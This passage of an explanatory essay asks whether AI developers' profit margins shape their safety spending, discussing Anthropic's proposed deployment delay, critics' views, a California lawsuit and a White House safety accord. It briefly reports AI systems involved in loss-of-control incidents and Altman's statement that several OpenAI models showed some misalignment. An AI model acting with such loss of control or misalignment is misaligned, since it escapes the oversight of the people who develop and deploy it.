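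Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the state of the art before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Falling margins would affect the delay and the transfers differently. Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $2 billion in profit each month. A six-week delay would cost about $2.8 billion. Transferring a hundred employees who each cost $1 million a year would cost $100 million a year, not counting the other work they could have done. If margins fell by half, the delay would cost $1.4 billion, while the employees would cost as much as before. As in the mines, a less profitable company might find it easier to wait and harder to pay for extra staff. But a company with close competitors could permanently lose customers by waiting, and the delay would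 then cost it more than six weeks of profit.

A six-week delay also spans more progress than it used to. The non-profit evaluator METR had just estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks in late 2026 brought about as much progress on such tasks as twelve weeks had the year before.

Investors did not seem alarmed. WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, to $106.45. The shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and one day's price can't show whether investors liked the delay or were reacting to something else. They may also have hoped that the new laws Amodei proposed would slow competitors. But the rise counts against the idea that shareholders always punish a company for putting safety first.

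### Doubts about the new commitments

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition can also make companies safer. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This pressure comes from competition for staff, so it could continue even while competition for customers reduces profits. He admits that it works best when Anthropic is in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

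Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, likes the idea but warns that candidates who want to seem like a good fit may tell Anthropic what it hopes to hear, which gives other companies a false impression of what matters to recruits. He also thinks the best current safety practices are far from adequate, so making other companies copy them does little good if everyone also moves faster. He accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but says it doesn't always do so, and that circumstances sometimes leave it little choice.

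Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Mowshowitz complains that evaluators have not received everything this implied, because the companies have valuable secrets and full access is expensive and annoying to provide. Providing such access is also a form of safety spending, though it may never appear in a budget.

David Robinson, who worked at OpenAI for more than three years, criticized the company in an essay summarized in Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. He said OpenAI fixes safety problems only after they appear, and argued that AI companies should learn from nuclear engineers and aviation experts. If he is right, the increase in safety work after July was a reaction to one failure and could fade as people forget it, even if margins stay high.

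California made a similar allegation in its lawsuit against OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accused the company of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and counted the Hugging Face attack among 80 incidents involving a loss of control. Altman, by contrast, says that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026).

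Some people in the industry objected to the slowdown itself, including Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who called Amodei's concerns a distraction. He said that laboratories should close if their experiments were unsafe, and he pointed out that companies could face civil and criminal liability for what their agents did. A slowdown could reduce Nvidia's sales of AI chips, but Huang's point about liability is serious, because liability would give a company some reason to prevent accidents whatever its margin. Amodei answers that companies need both liability and regulation.

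### Why margins are hard to separate from everything else

Anthropic's margins were rising in 2026, so that year's changes can't show how safety spending responds to falling margins. When it announced the November delay, the company had just raised a lot of money from new shareholders. The delay is consistent with companies spending more on safety when they can afford it, but Anthropic weakened its pledge on pausing while its revenue was growing rapidly.

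OpenAI is a slightly better test because its losses grew in the second quarter of 2026. Even so, its researchers put more time into safety, so it wasn't funding that work only from what was left after other costs. But OpenAI could still raise money from investors, and the Hugging Face attack gave it an urgent reason to act. Its losses may have limited the increase.

Politics changed at the same time. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies signed a White House accord that called for independent assessments of their safety controls. OpenAI later gave four outside organizations deep access to its models and systems, and said this work supported its commitments under the accord. OpenAI also faced the lawsuit in California. A company in that position might spend more on safety to satisfy a government or a court, even if it expected lower profits.

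The models were also becoming more dangerous. Altman told TIME that OpenAI slowed down because several of its most powerful models had shown some misalignment while improving faster than expected, not just because of the Hugging Face incident. More capable models can increase both revenue and the need for safety work, so the two could rise together even if neither affected the other.

The economists who studied workplaces could compare companies that gained cash with similar companies that did not. A comparable test for AI would need a price war that hurt some developers much more than others, in a period without a major accident or new law. Researchers would also need to know how much each company spent separately on required tests, monitoring and long-term research, because a company could move its long-term alignment researchers to release testing and still report the same number of safety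 staff.
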